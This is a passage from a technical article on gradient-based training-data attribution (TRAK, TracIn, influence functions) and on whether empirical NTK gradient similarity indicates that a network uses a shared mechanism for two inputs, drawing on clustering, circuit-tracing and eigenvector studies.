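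Inverting the matrix also magnifies weak directions, including any that contain mostly noise. The usual remedy is damping, which means adding a constant to the diagonal before inverting. Adding 100 to both diagonal entries in the example changes the scores to 0.22 for U and 0.18 for V, which are almost equal again. Heavy damping brings the method back towards the plain inner product.

### TRAK: a leave-one-out formula for the after kernel

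Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built a method directly on the after kernel. Its name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". They replaced the trained network with its first-order expansion, which is a linear model whose features are the parameter gradients, and applied a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. The method has four main steps:

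1. Take the log-odds of the right answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the output, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that answer.
2. Compute its gradient on each example and randomly project it to a shorter vector $\phi$.
3. Score each training example by $\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x')\,(1-p(x'))$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training set.
4. Average over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and set small scores to zero.

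The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the Gram matrix from the two-dimensional example. The error weight $1-p(x')$ is close to zero for examples that the network labels correctly with high confidence. Because the weight depends only on the training example, the score is not symmetric.

| Method | Gradient | $M$ | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After kernel | Output | Identity | End of training |
| TracIn | Loss | Identity | Several checkpoints |
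| Influence functions | Loss | Inverse Hessian | End of training |
| TRAK | Log-odds, with an error weight on $x'$ | Inverse Gram matrix | End of training, several networks |

### Causing an output and being treated alike

Data-attribution methods mostly try to find the training examples that caused an output. Charpiat and colleagues asked which inputs a network treats alike, so they left out the loss, the labels and the inverse Hessian. A training example can score high on influence over an output and low on similarity to the input, or the reverse.

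Suppose $x$ and two training examples all have gradients of length 1, and $M$ is the identity. The first example is nearly a copy of $x$, with a cosine of 0.98, but the network gives its right answer a probability of 0.999. Its error weight is therefore 0.001, and its score is 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The second example has a cosine of only 0.2, but the network gives its right answer a probability of 0.1, so its error weight is 0.9 and its score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second example scores about 180 times higher, although it is far less similar to $x$.

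A photograph that was not in the training set can have a kernel value near 1 with $x$, yet it had no part in producing the output. If the training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one may change almost nothing, even though the pair had a large effect. Pruthi and colleagues use this case to argue for TracIn, which credits each copy with the training steps that used it, over leave-one-out methods. So there is more than one reasonable way to measure how much a training example contributed to an output.

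*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data by similarity under the model's own encoder. It explicitly distinguishes this similarity from training influence, about which it makes no claim.

Park and colleagues showed the difference with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For one image, the nearest training example in the model's embedding space was a picture of a polar bear, which TRAK gave a negative score. They also removed 400 training examples for each of 100 image-caption pairs and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest reduced the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for removing the nearest neighbours. Removing TracIn's choices had no significant effect. The nearest neighbours were chosen by activation similarity, so this experiment does not test the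 eNTK itself.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues used mT5-small, a language model they had fine-tuned on short texts stating facts. BM25, a search method that scores shared words, was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that state a given fact. On a scale where 1 means that a correct text always comes first, BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. But when the researchers removed the texts TRAK chose and fine-tuned the model again, its accuracy on the facts fell by 34%. It fell by only 10% when they removed BM25's choices, and by 12% when they removed the texts that the benchmark lists as stating the facts.

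Errors in the benchmark may account for some of this. Park and colleagues also suggest that the model combines facts. For example, it could name the country of the largest pyramid after learning that the pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern, so that training on a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps it call a person from Korea "Korean".

### Scoring methods by retraining

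Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to test causal claims more systematically. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. For each test example, an attribution method predicts the output of a network trained on a given half by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in that half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over 2,000 test examples.

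On CIFAR-10, TRAK's predictions of retraining results reached a rank correlation of 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five networks. These correlations are useful but far from a complete account of how the data shaped the outputs. In a separate test with shorter projections, TRAK scored 0.100 with networks trained for one epoch and 0.308 with networks trained for 25. Gradients from a barely trained network therefore predict retraining results much less well, which fits the finding that the kernel improves during training.

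Park and colleagues also compared the methods with datamodels, which fit a score for each training example to the results of training thousands of networks on different subsets of the data. The correlation with the datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. The comparison does not isolate the effect of $M$, because TRAK also averages over many networks and uses a different output.

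### Kernel surrogates

Engel and colleagues tested gradient similarity in another way, by checking how closely the linear classifiers they had trained on kernel values match the network. Such a classifier is a kernel surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. With the normalised trace kernel, it gives training example $i$ the following attribution for class $c$:

$$W_{c,i}\,K(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{N}.$$

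Here $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and biases, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The attributions sum exactly to the surrogate's score for the class, so they explain the network only to the extent that the surrogate matches it.

Engel and colleagues tested eight combinations of network and dataset and found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.88 between the surrogate's confidence in the correct class and the network's. This means that the two models ordered about 85% to 94% of pairs of test inputs the same way. The surrogates' accuracy was within about two percentage points of the networks'.

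The agreement is substantial, but some of it may arise because the surrogate and the network learned from the same labels. On ResNet18, a surrogate built from activation similarity over several layers did almost as well as the trace kernel (0.77 compared with 0.78), so the agreement there is not specific to gradients. On BERT the gap was larger (0.65 compared with 0.81). Engel and colleagues did not retrain the networks on altered data, so their results do not show that the examples with high attributions caused the outputs.

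Engel and colleagues found no case in which a few training examples dominated the attribution. The contributions came from the bulk of the data, and they warn that showing only the top few examples can mislead. TRAK, by contrast, sets small scores to zero because in earlier retraining experiments each output depended on few training examples. Both findings can be right, because a surrogate divides up the whole class score, including what every member of the class contributes, whereas retraining measures what changes when particular examples are missing. Engel and colleagues also think that normalising the kernel spreads the attribution more evenly.

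### Tests of similarity-based explanations

Hanawa and colleagues tested gradient similarity as a way to explain predictions to people by showing them similar training examples. They used six image, text and tabular datasets, and set three minimal requirements:

- The ranking of training examples should differ between a trained network and a randomly initialised one.
- The most similar training example should belong to the predicted class.
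- If the experimenters merge the classes into two random groups and train on those, the most similar example should still come from the same original class.

All the gradient measures passed the first test. The table gives average success rates on the other two.

| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
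| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence functions, normalised | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of activations, all layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The unnormalised measures failed mainly because a few training examples had very large gradients, and using the inverse Hessian didn't help. Even after normalisation, influence functions did worse than the plain cosine, although errors in estimating the inverse Hessian could be partly responsible.

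The score of 0.996 is less impressive than it looks because the measure is computed partly from the class labels. Hanawa and colleagues show that for logistic regression, the cosine between two loss gradients equals the cosine between the inputs times the cosine between the output errors. The second factor is never negative when two examples have the same label.

The merged-class test is more informative because the labels no longer separate the original classes. On this test, the gradient cosine scores only slightly higher than activation similarity, and raw inputs already score 0.621. Most of the gradient cosine's success could therefore come from the inputs resembling each other.

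Together with the results of Park and colleagues, these tests show that the two questions are very different. The gradient cosine did best at finding similar examples, but the scores of a closely related method, which also measures how closely gradient directions agree, had a correlation of only 0.03 with the datamodel scores.

### Attribution in language models

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to test an attribution method is rarely practical. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers often test attribution on practical tasks instead, such as tracing facts or selecting training data. Another alternative that takes less compute is the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measures how much more likely the output becomes. *Data Attribution in Large Language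 Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test and checks it by retraining from scratch without those examples. The check is important because loss-gradient similarity at the final parameters already predicts the effect of a small extra step, so examples could score well on the tail-patch test even if they did not shape the finished model.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts so that they would know the true source of each answer. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about fictitious functions that always return the same value, then asked about those functions in wording that the documents never used. If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that the attribution method ranks in its top $N$.

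TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. The recall of EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function has a unique name.

Some decline is what one would expect from a leave-one-out method, since removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact changes little. But the plain inner product, which doesn't discount repeated directions, also failed. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over all the tokens in a document, when only a few tokens carry the fact. They also blame the error weight, which almost removes the loss gradients of confidently predicted tokens:

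$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the hardest setting, the plain inner product of loss gradients had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 0.35 with log-odds gradients that omit the error weight, to 0.30 with only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens kept, and to 1.00 with both changes.

Log-odds gradients also improved the retraining scores of TRAK, EK-FAC and the plain inner product by a factor of up to 4.9 on the benchmark that Park and colleagues had used. This is surprising because a training example changes the parameters more when the model's error on it is larger, and log-odds gradients, like the eNTK, leave out that error. A likely reason is that the error weight is computed from the model's errors at the end of training. The model may have learned a fact from a token when its error on that token was large, but by the end of training that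 error is close to zero. The path kernel formula weights each training step by the error at that step, so final errors are a poor replacement.

A shared component can also mislead attribution in language models. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) made 35 datasets by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text. For each pair of datasets, they computed the average cosine between loss gradients, corrected for noise in single examples. Across eight models, the cosine was about 0.4 for datasets with the same kind of answer format but different tasks, and near zero for datasets with the same task but different kinds of format.

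These averages are taken over whole datasets, so two particular questions could still share more than their format. But the result affects how people choose training data. LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning examples by gradient cosine, chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool when the target was a multiple-choice benchmark. Kim and colleagues accept that examples in the right format can improve benchmark scores, but they dispute that such examples must exercise the same skill.

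An inverse matrix might reduce this problem, but large-scale methods sometimes drop it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on LoRIF, which brought gradient attribution to models with 70 billion parameters, but omits LoRIF's curvature correction on the grounds that only the ranking of documents matters. But the correction can change the ranking. In the two-dimensional example, a new document with gradient (10, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.99 with $x$, and one with gradient (10, 5) has a cosine of 0.96. Rescaling the gradients by $M^{1/2}$ reverses the order, with cosines of 0.80 for the first document and 0.96 for the second.

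In practice, the choice of method affects which training data appear influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Methods of the same type were partly interchangeable, but methods of different types agreed only partially on which data were influential.

### What predicting retraining implies about mechanisms

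A good retraining score is evidence that gradients contain information about how outputs depend on the training data. It also supports TRAK's approximation of the network as a linear model built on the after kernel. But it is only indirect evidence that two inputs share a mechanism, because a mechanism belongs to one trained network and retraining produces different networks. Networks trained on different halves of the data may compute the same output in different ways, and TRAK averages its scores over several such networks.

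A training example can also cause an output even when the model uses different mechanisms for the example and the output. If a model answers the pyramid question by combining two facts, a text about Giza supplies one of them, but the model can predict the next word of that text without using the other fact or combining the two facts. The "Bulgarian" and "Korean" example more strongly suggests a shared mechanism, since the model could form both words with one rule. But removing the Bulgarian text could lower accuracy for other reasons, such as giving the model less practice with sentences of that form.

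A low retraining score for a single example is equally inconclusive about whether two inputs share a mechanism. The network may use the same mechanism on fifty documents that teach one fact, even though removing any one of them from training has almost no effect. To show that two inputs share a mechanism, one has to alter the components of the trained network that produce the output on one input, without retraining, and check whether the output on the other also changes.

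## Do inputs that the kernel groups together share a mechanism?

Researchers often look for shared mechanisms by grouping inputs with similar gradients and checking whether the groups make sense. Many of the groups do, such as one from a small language model that consisted of texts in which the next token continues a sequence of numbers. But when researchers later traced the computation behind a group of this kind, they found several mechanisms, so inputs in a group that makes sense don't necessarily share a single mechanism.

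### From shared parameters to a shared mechanism

The argument for treating gradient similarity as a sign of a shared mechanism has four steps:

1. Each mechanism occupies certain parameters, and different mechanisms occupy mostly different ones.
2. The output on an input is sensitive to the parameters of the mechanism that produces it, and insensitive to most others.
3. If the same mechanism produces the outputs on two inputs, both gradients are therefore large on the same parameters, with matching signs.
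4. Little else makes gradients match, so a high inner product indicates a shared mechanism.

What one can prove is much weaker. Suppose the output on $x$ depends only on a set of parameters $S$, the output on $x'$ depends only on a set $S'$, and no parameter belongs to both. The derivative of $f(x)$ is zero for every parameter outside $S$, and the derivative of $f(x')$ is zero for every parameter outside $S'$. Every parameter lies outside at least one of the sets, so every product in the kernel contains a zero:

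$$K_\theta(x,x')=\sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_i}=0.$$

If the kernel is not zero, both outputs are therefore sensitive to at least one common parameter. This is a weak condition, since an output bias alone satisfies it. The proof also works for directions in parameter space that combine many parameters. Rotating the axes leaves inner products unchanged, so the kernel is also zero when two outputs depend on orthogonal directions.

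A kernel value of zero does not prove that the two inputs' gradients involve separate parameters. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, -1) involve the same two parameters, but their inner product is zero because the products, 1 and -1, cancel.

The rest of the argument is empirical. Charpiat and colleagues' theorems don't prove it, because they require the two inputs' gradients to be equal. A network can even depend on a parameter while being insensitive to small changes in it. For example, if a unit applies a sigmoid to a weight of 5 times an input of 1, its output is 0.993. The derivative with respect to the weight is only 0.007, yet setting the weight to zero would lower the output to 0.5.

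### Do mechanisms have parameters of their own?

It is hard to test whether mechanisms occupy separate parameters while researchers disagree about what counts as a mechanism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes a similar disagreement over the word "feature". Interpretability researchers use it for parts of a network that match a human concept, usually without defining it exactly, while theorists use a kernel-based definition that is exact but hard to interpret.

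Experiments on small networks give mixed results. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks to decide whether certain bits of an input contain an odd number of ones. Control bits in the input selected the subtask, which determined which bits to count. Two of the subtasks used entirely different bits. They removed the neurons that mattered least for one of these two, keeping only as many as they needed to recover its accuracy with a little more training. They could often still recover some accuracy on the other subtask, so the remaining neurons had served both. The degree of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks the subtasks separated well.

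Two mechanisms could use the same neurons but depend on different directions in parameter space. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) searched for such directions in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. For each input, they took the gradient of the difference between its output and the output on another, randomly chosen input. They then looked for a set of directions from which a few could be combined to approximate any one gradient.

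In a toy network that compresses five features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them, the method found five directions in parameter space, one for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Moving the parameters along one direction changed the outputs mainly on inputs that contained the matching feature. This intervention confirmed that gradients had located the parameters behind each computation in this network.

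Chrisman and colleagues doubt that circuits in real networks are this separate. A network has at most as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has parameters, so keeping every circuit separate would limit how many circuits it can hold. If circuits overlap, two inputs that use different mechanisms can have a kernel value well above zero.

There is some evidence that mechanisms in language models are sparse, meaning that each input uses few of the model's parts. MATS, a research fellowship programme, describes a method that splits a language model's parameters into subcomponents, only a small fraction of which are needed to account for the model's behaviour on any one input. The small sets of subcomponents used by two different inputs can still overlap.

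### Clustering tokens by their gradients

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* is the best-known attempt to find mechanisms from gradients. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that larger models perform better because they learn more quanta. To look for quanta in a language model, they used gradient similarity as a proxy for "mechanistic similarity".

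They worked with the smallest model in the Pythia series, which has 19 million parameters apart from its token embeddings. The method had five steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens from a large text collection to which the model gave a probability of at least about 90%.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token, using only the attention and MLP layers (an MLP is a small fully connected network inside each block of the model).
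3. Compute the cosine $c$ between every two gradients.
4. Convert it to the angular similarity $1-\arccos(c)/\pi$, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
5. Apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong similarities inside them and weak ones between them, and ask for 400 groups.

Many but not all of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. The texts in the number-sequence cluster continued with different numbers, so they shared a rule rather than a next token. In most clusters, however, the texts had the same next token. Michaud and colleagues read these texts and judged that they usually also shared a reason for that token.

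The method favours clusters with the same next token, because it compares loss gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the output error is

$$\delta=(1-p)(q-e),$$

where $e$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $q$ describes how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. If two texts have the same correct token, the cosine between their errors is always between 0.5 and 1. If the correct tokens differ, it is never above 0.5. Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the output matrix because these may reflect the output more than the computation. But the error still reaches every earlier layer through the backpropagated signal, so part of this advantage can remain.

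The number-sequence cluster is better evidence because its correct tokens differ. But the model's second and third choices were probably also numbers, which would make the errors more alike.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Each input had 100 random task bits, and one active control bit selected which three of them the network had to check. Angular similarity was higher on average between inputs from the same subtask than between inputs from different ones. Overlap between the raw inputs explains little of this difference, because any two inputs share about 25 active task bits by chance, and inputs from the same subtask share only one more bit, the control bit. The higher similarity therefore came mostly from what the network did with the control bit. This is a clear success, but the result is an average over many pairs, and the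 task was designed to have separate parts.

They also clustered 10,000 tokens from TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", which is unsurprising because the contexts are nearly identical. A more interesting cluster contained different nouns, each of which had appeared earlier in its story.

### Reservations about the clusters

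Michaud and colleagues call their proxy crude and their method "neither very principled nor scalable". They present the clusters as examples of skills to study further and say that clustering does not explain how the model performs those skills.

The method assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum, which "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" regards as probably unrealistic. When the paper compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. Suppose a token uses two mechanisms whose gradients have equal length and are at right angles. Its gradient then has a cosine of 0.71 with the gradients of tokens that use only one of the two mechanisms, whichever one it is, while tokens that use only the first have a cosine of 0 with tokens that use only the second. Spectral clustering puts every token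 in exactly one group, so if it separates those two kinds of token, it also has to separate the token that uses both mechanisms from at least one of them.

The paper's appendix contains further evidence against the proxy. Michaud and colleagues excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text, partly because such tokens are common and partly because early experiments suggested that the method had trouble grouping them. This kind of copying, known as induction, is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. If gradients reliably tracked shared mechanisms, copied tokens should have been easy to group. But the correct tokens vary from text to text, so their output errors differ, and these differences may have outweighed the shared mechanism.

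### Looking inside the clusters

Marks and colleagues traced the computation behind clusters of this kind in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used Pythia-70M, which is the same model with its token embeddings included in the parameter count. They clustered texts with variants of the earlier method, based on activations, gradients or both, and then searched for a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features for each cluster. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features, many of which a person can recognise. A feature belongs to the circuit if setting it to zero would substantially change the probability of the correct token.

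Two clusters that each seemed to represent one mechanism turned out to contain "a union of distinct mechanisms". One of them was about continuing number sequences. Its circuit included general features for finding the next number and several narrow features that recognise repeated patterns. For example, if a text contains "A3" and later another "A", a narrow feature copies information from the 3, and a general feature turns it into a 4.

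In the other cluster, the next token was "to" before a verb. One feature raised the probability of "to" after words that can take an infinitive, such as "want". Another was active on the objects of verbs or prepositions and raised the probability of "to" after them, as in "asked her to". A reader would probably describe both features as predicting "to", and the clustering did not distinguish between them.

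This is the most direct evidence on whether gradient clusters correspond to mechanisms, and it is unfavourable. However, the clustering sometimes used activations, so these two clusters are not a test of gradients alone. The analysis also relied on people interpreting features by hand, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes evaluating such clusters as an open problem.

"Union" also covers two situations. In the number cluster, copying and counting can work together on one prediction, so two texts could both use the combination. The "to" cluster is a stronger counterexample, because there the model seems to reach the same answer in two ways.

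*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) re-examined the number-sequence behaviour by automatically grouping features according to their role in circuits. It found one group that helps recognise an opening bracket and another made up of induction features. These are groups of features rather than texts, so they may all contribute to the same prediction. But they support the view that this model's skill at continuing number sequences can be divided into parts.

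### Eigenvectors in a network with a known algorithm

Clusters in a language model are hard to check because nobody knows all of its mechanisms. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin therefore began with networks whose algorithm is known. Lin computed the kernel's leading eigenvectors instead of clustering inputs. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input, so one can compare it directly with a feature that also has one value per input.

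The task was addition modulo 29, in which the answer starts again from 0 after 28. There are 841 possible pairs of numbers $(a,b)$, and Lin trained on 70% of them. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units that square their inputs:

$$f(x)=W^{(2)}\bigl(W^{(1)}x\bigr)^2.$$

The network first memorised the training pairs. Later, between epochs 75 and 100, it suddenly learned to answer the other pairs, which is an example of grokking.

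Earlier work had established how such a network computes the answer after grokking. The first layer turns $a$ and $b$ into waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi kb/29)$, for $k$ from 1 to 14. Squaring their sum multiplies the waves together, and a standard identity turns each product into waves of the sum and the difference:

$$2\cos u\cos v=\cos(u+v)+\cos(u-v).$$

The last layer combines the waves of $a+b$ so that they reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

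This gives four families of features: waves of $a$, of $b$, of $a+b$ and of $a-b$. Each family has a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies, or 28 features. The kernel's eigenvalues fell into two distinct blocks by size. Each block had 56 eigenvectors, equal to the number of features in two families.

Lin measured how well each block covers a family on a scale from 0 to 28, where random vectors score about 1.8. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves of the input numbers, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves of $a+b$. Networks trained on addition modulo 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks, each the size of two families.

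The first block is weak evidence of what the network learned, because it matches the waves of $a$ and $b$ even before training. In Lin's explanation, the first layer's share of the kernel contains the inner product of the two inputs, which for different pairs is 1 if they have the same $a$ or the same $b$, and 0 otherwise. An untrained network treats all the numbers roughly alike, so shifting every $a$ by the same amount barely changes the kernel. Any kernel with that symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors.

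The second block is better evidence. It hardly matched the waves of $a+b$ at the start of training. The match then improved smoothly, and fastest around the onset of grokking.

After training, the second block consists of the 56 waves that depend only on $a+b$ or $a-b$, which are the ones that the algorithm computes. Symmetry alone cannot explain this, because it allows 784 waves that vary with both $a$ and $b$, and before training there is no reason for the kernel to weight any of them more heavily than the others.

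Even so, about half of the second block describes features that don't contribute to the answer. These are the waves of $a-b$, which the hidden units compute as a by-product of squaring and which cancel in the output. The kernel still includes them because an output weight's gradient does not depend on whether the activation contributes to the final answer.

### A transformer with its own frequencies

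A one-layer transformer learns a related algorithm for the same task, but it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In the main experiment it used two, $k=1$ and $k=12$. The task's symmetry does not determine which frequencies the transformer uses, so if the kernel matches them, the match must come from training.

Lin computed a separate kernel for each group of weights and compared its leading eigenvectors with waves at those two frequencies. Two frequencies give four features, so a perfect score is 4. For three groups of weights, in the attention layer and the two MLP matrices, the five leading eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.90 for the waves of $a$ added to the same waves of $b$. For the output matrix, the five leading eigenvectors scored 3.97 for the waves of $a+b$, the feature closest to the answer. Random vectors scored less than 0.2.

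In four more runs, the match was generally weaker, especially in networks that had not finished learning. The output matrix scored 4.36 out of 8 for the waves of $a+b$ in a run with 67% accuracy on new pairs, and 3.94 out of 4 in a run with 100% accuracy.

Lin found strong matches with the waves of $a+b$ in only two kernels. The kernel of the output matrix for a single answer is exactly the activation similarity at the last layer. The kernel of the second MLP matrix is the activation similarity of the MLP's hidden units multiplied by a constant. Comparing activations would therefore have found the same patterns, so these results show less about gradients than they first appear to.

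### Grammar in a language model

Lin then tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, where the kernel of a weight matrix in an early or middle block also depends on the layers above it. The data were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, divided equally among eight parts of speech. A passage's actual next word and the model's predicted next word both had to be the part of speech it was grouped under. An automatic tagger added further labels for the predicted word, such as plural or past tense, bringing the total to 14 grammatical features.

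For each of the model's 18 blocks, Lin computed the kernel's 25 leading eigenvectors. For comparison, Lin also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 25 leading directions in which the model's activations vary most. For each grammatical feature, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best candidate from each method and the other half to score it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance.

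The eigenvectors scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, including nouns (0.994 against 0.964) and plurals (0.799 against 0.718). PCA scored higher only on the third person (0.859 against 0.841). In three repeats with newly drawn passages, PCA scored higher on at most three features.

The advantage over PCA is consistent but often small, and PCA is a fairly weak baseline. Lin chose it because the dataset was too small to train a sparse autoencoder. The labels also describe the word the model is about to produce, so a high score shows that an eigenvector tracks the type of output. The model may still use different mechanisms to produce outputs of the same type.

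In each of the 20 highest-scoring passages for one eigenvector from block 16, the next word is a verb in its base form. Most of the passages end in "to", as in "Lily started to", but others end in "didn't" or "can". The model might have one mechanism for base-form verbs, or it might have learned separately which words follow "to" and which follow "didn't". The eigenvector would look the same in either case. Lin describes the results as correlational because none of the experiments changed the model to test the effect on its behaviour.

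### From eigenvectors to pairs of inputs

An eigenvector describes a pattern across a whole dataset, while the question of a shared mechanism concerns particular inputs. The two are connected by a standard formula. If $\psi_m(x)$ is the number that eigenvector $m$ assigns to input $x$, and $\lambda_m$ is its eigenvalue, then for a single output

$$K_\theta(x,x')=\sum_m \lambda_m\,\psi_m(x)\,\psi_m(x').$$

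The kernel value for two inputs is therefore the sum of their agreement on every pattern. Two inputs can agree strongly on one learned feature and still have a low total because they disagree on others. The separate terms, unlike the total, show which patterns a high value comes from.

In modular addition, the kernel value for a pair of inputs can be a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. If all the eigenvalues within a block are equal, then, up to a constant, the waves of $a+b$ contribute 28 to the kernel value of two additions with the same answer and -1 to that of two additions with different answers. The waves of $a$, $b$ and $a-b$ follow the same pattern, depending on whether the two additions have the same value of $a$, $b$ or $a-b$ respectively.

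The additions 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer, so the waves of $a+b$ add 28 to their kernel value. The additions 3 + 5 and 10 + 20 differ in all four quantities, so all four families lower their kernel value slightly. Yet the trained network uses the same algorithm for all three additions. Its kernel separates additions by the quantities that the algorithm computes, so a low value does not indicate a different algorithm.

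### Changing the model along a shared gradient direction

An experiment with training gradients provides some of the causal evidence that the eigenvector studies lack. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, training only 2.2 million added parameters. Rosser computed the loss gradient for each pair, rescaled it so that steep directions dominated less, and searched for 500 directions, called atoms, such that each gradient could be approximated by combining a few of them.

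Each atom's coherence score is the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and five scored above 0.5. Those five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. The atoms grouped examples by the kind of response rather than by topic, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that loss gradients follow the format of an answer.

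Rosser then moved the model's parameters along five of the atoms, in both directions and by different amounts, and counted how often each behaviour appeared in responses to 100 test questions.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
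| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Some of this effect follows from how the atoms are built. If many examples share a gradient component, a small step against that component lowers the loss on all of them. The effect also carried over to new questions and to larger steps, which is the informative part.

The increases are also better evidence than the decreases, because general damage to a model's parameters can stop it from producing a format. The model stopped giving coherent answers after large steps along the yes-or-no atom. Comparing each atom with random directions of the same length would help separate a specific effect from general damage.

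In this experiment, higher coherence, meaning more similar gradients, did not predict greater control over the behaviour. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five but produced by far the largest increase, while the yes-or-no atom had the highest score and raised its behaviour by only 12 percentage points. Rosser suggests that the effect also depends on how strongly the model already shows the behaviour.

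Successful steering also doesn't show that the original model used one mechanism for all the affected questions. A change to the parameters can add a tendency to write bulleted lists even if several different mechanisms produced those lists before the change.

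## When does the kernel give a misleading answer about mechanisms?

The kernel value for two inputs can be high when the network handles them by different mechanisms, or low when it handles them by the same one. Rewriting the weights can also change the value, even if the network still computes the same function. Each of these errors has an identifiable cause and at least a partial fix, but several of the fixes remove real similarity as well as spurious similarity.

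### Rescaling a unit

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So multiplying a unit's output weight by 10 and dividing its incoming weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. *The Loss Kernel* points out that the size of a gradient is therefore not always meaningful by itself.

The earlier two-route network, $f(x) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, illustrates the problem. Its inputs were A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (1, 1). The table gives their cosines with the original weights, after the change just described to the first unit, and after the reverse change.

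| Pair | Original weights | Output weight × 10, incoming weights ÷ 10 | Output weight ÷ 10, incoming weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A and D | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| C and D | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

D uses both units equally, and with the original weights it is equally similar to A and C. After either change, the first unit accounts for nearly all of D's gradient, so D looks much more like A. Rescaling the second unit instead would make D look like C. The units play the same role in every column, so the differences between columns can't reflect differences in mechanism.

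Most language models don't use ReLUs, but their attention weights can be rescaled in a similar way. The score that determines how strongly one token attends to another is usually a product of a "query" and a "key", so multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves it unchanged.

### Weighting by the Fisher matrix

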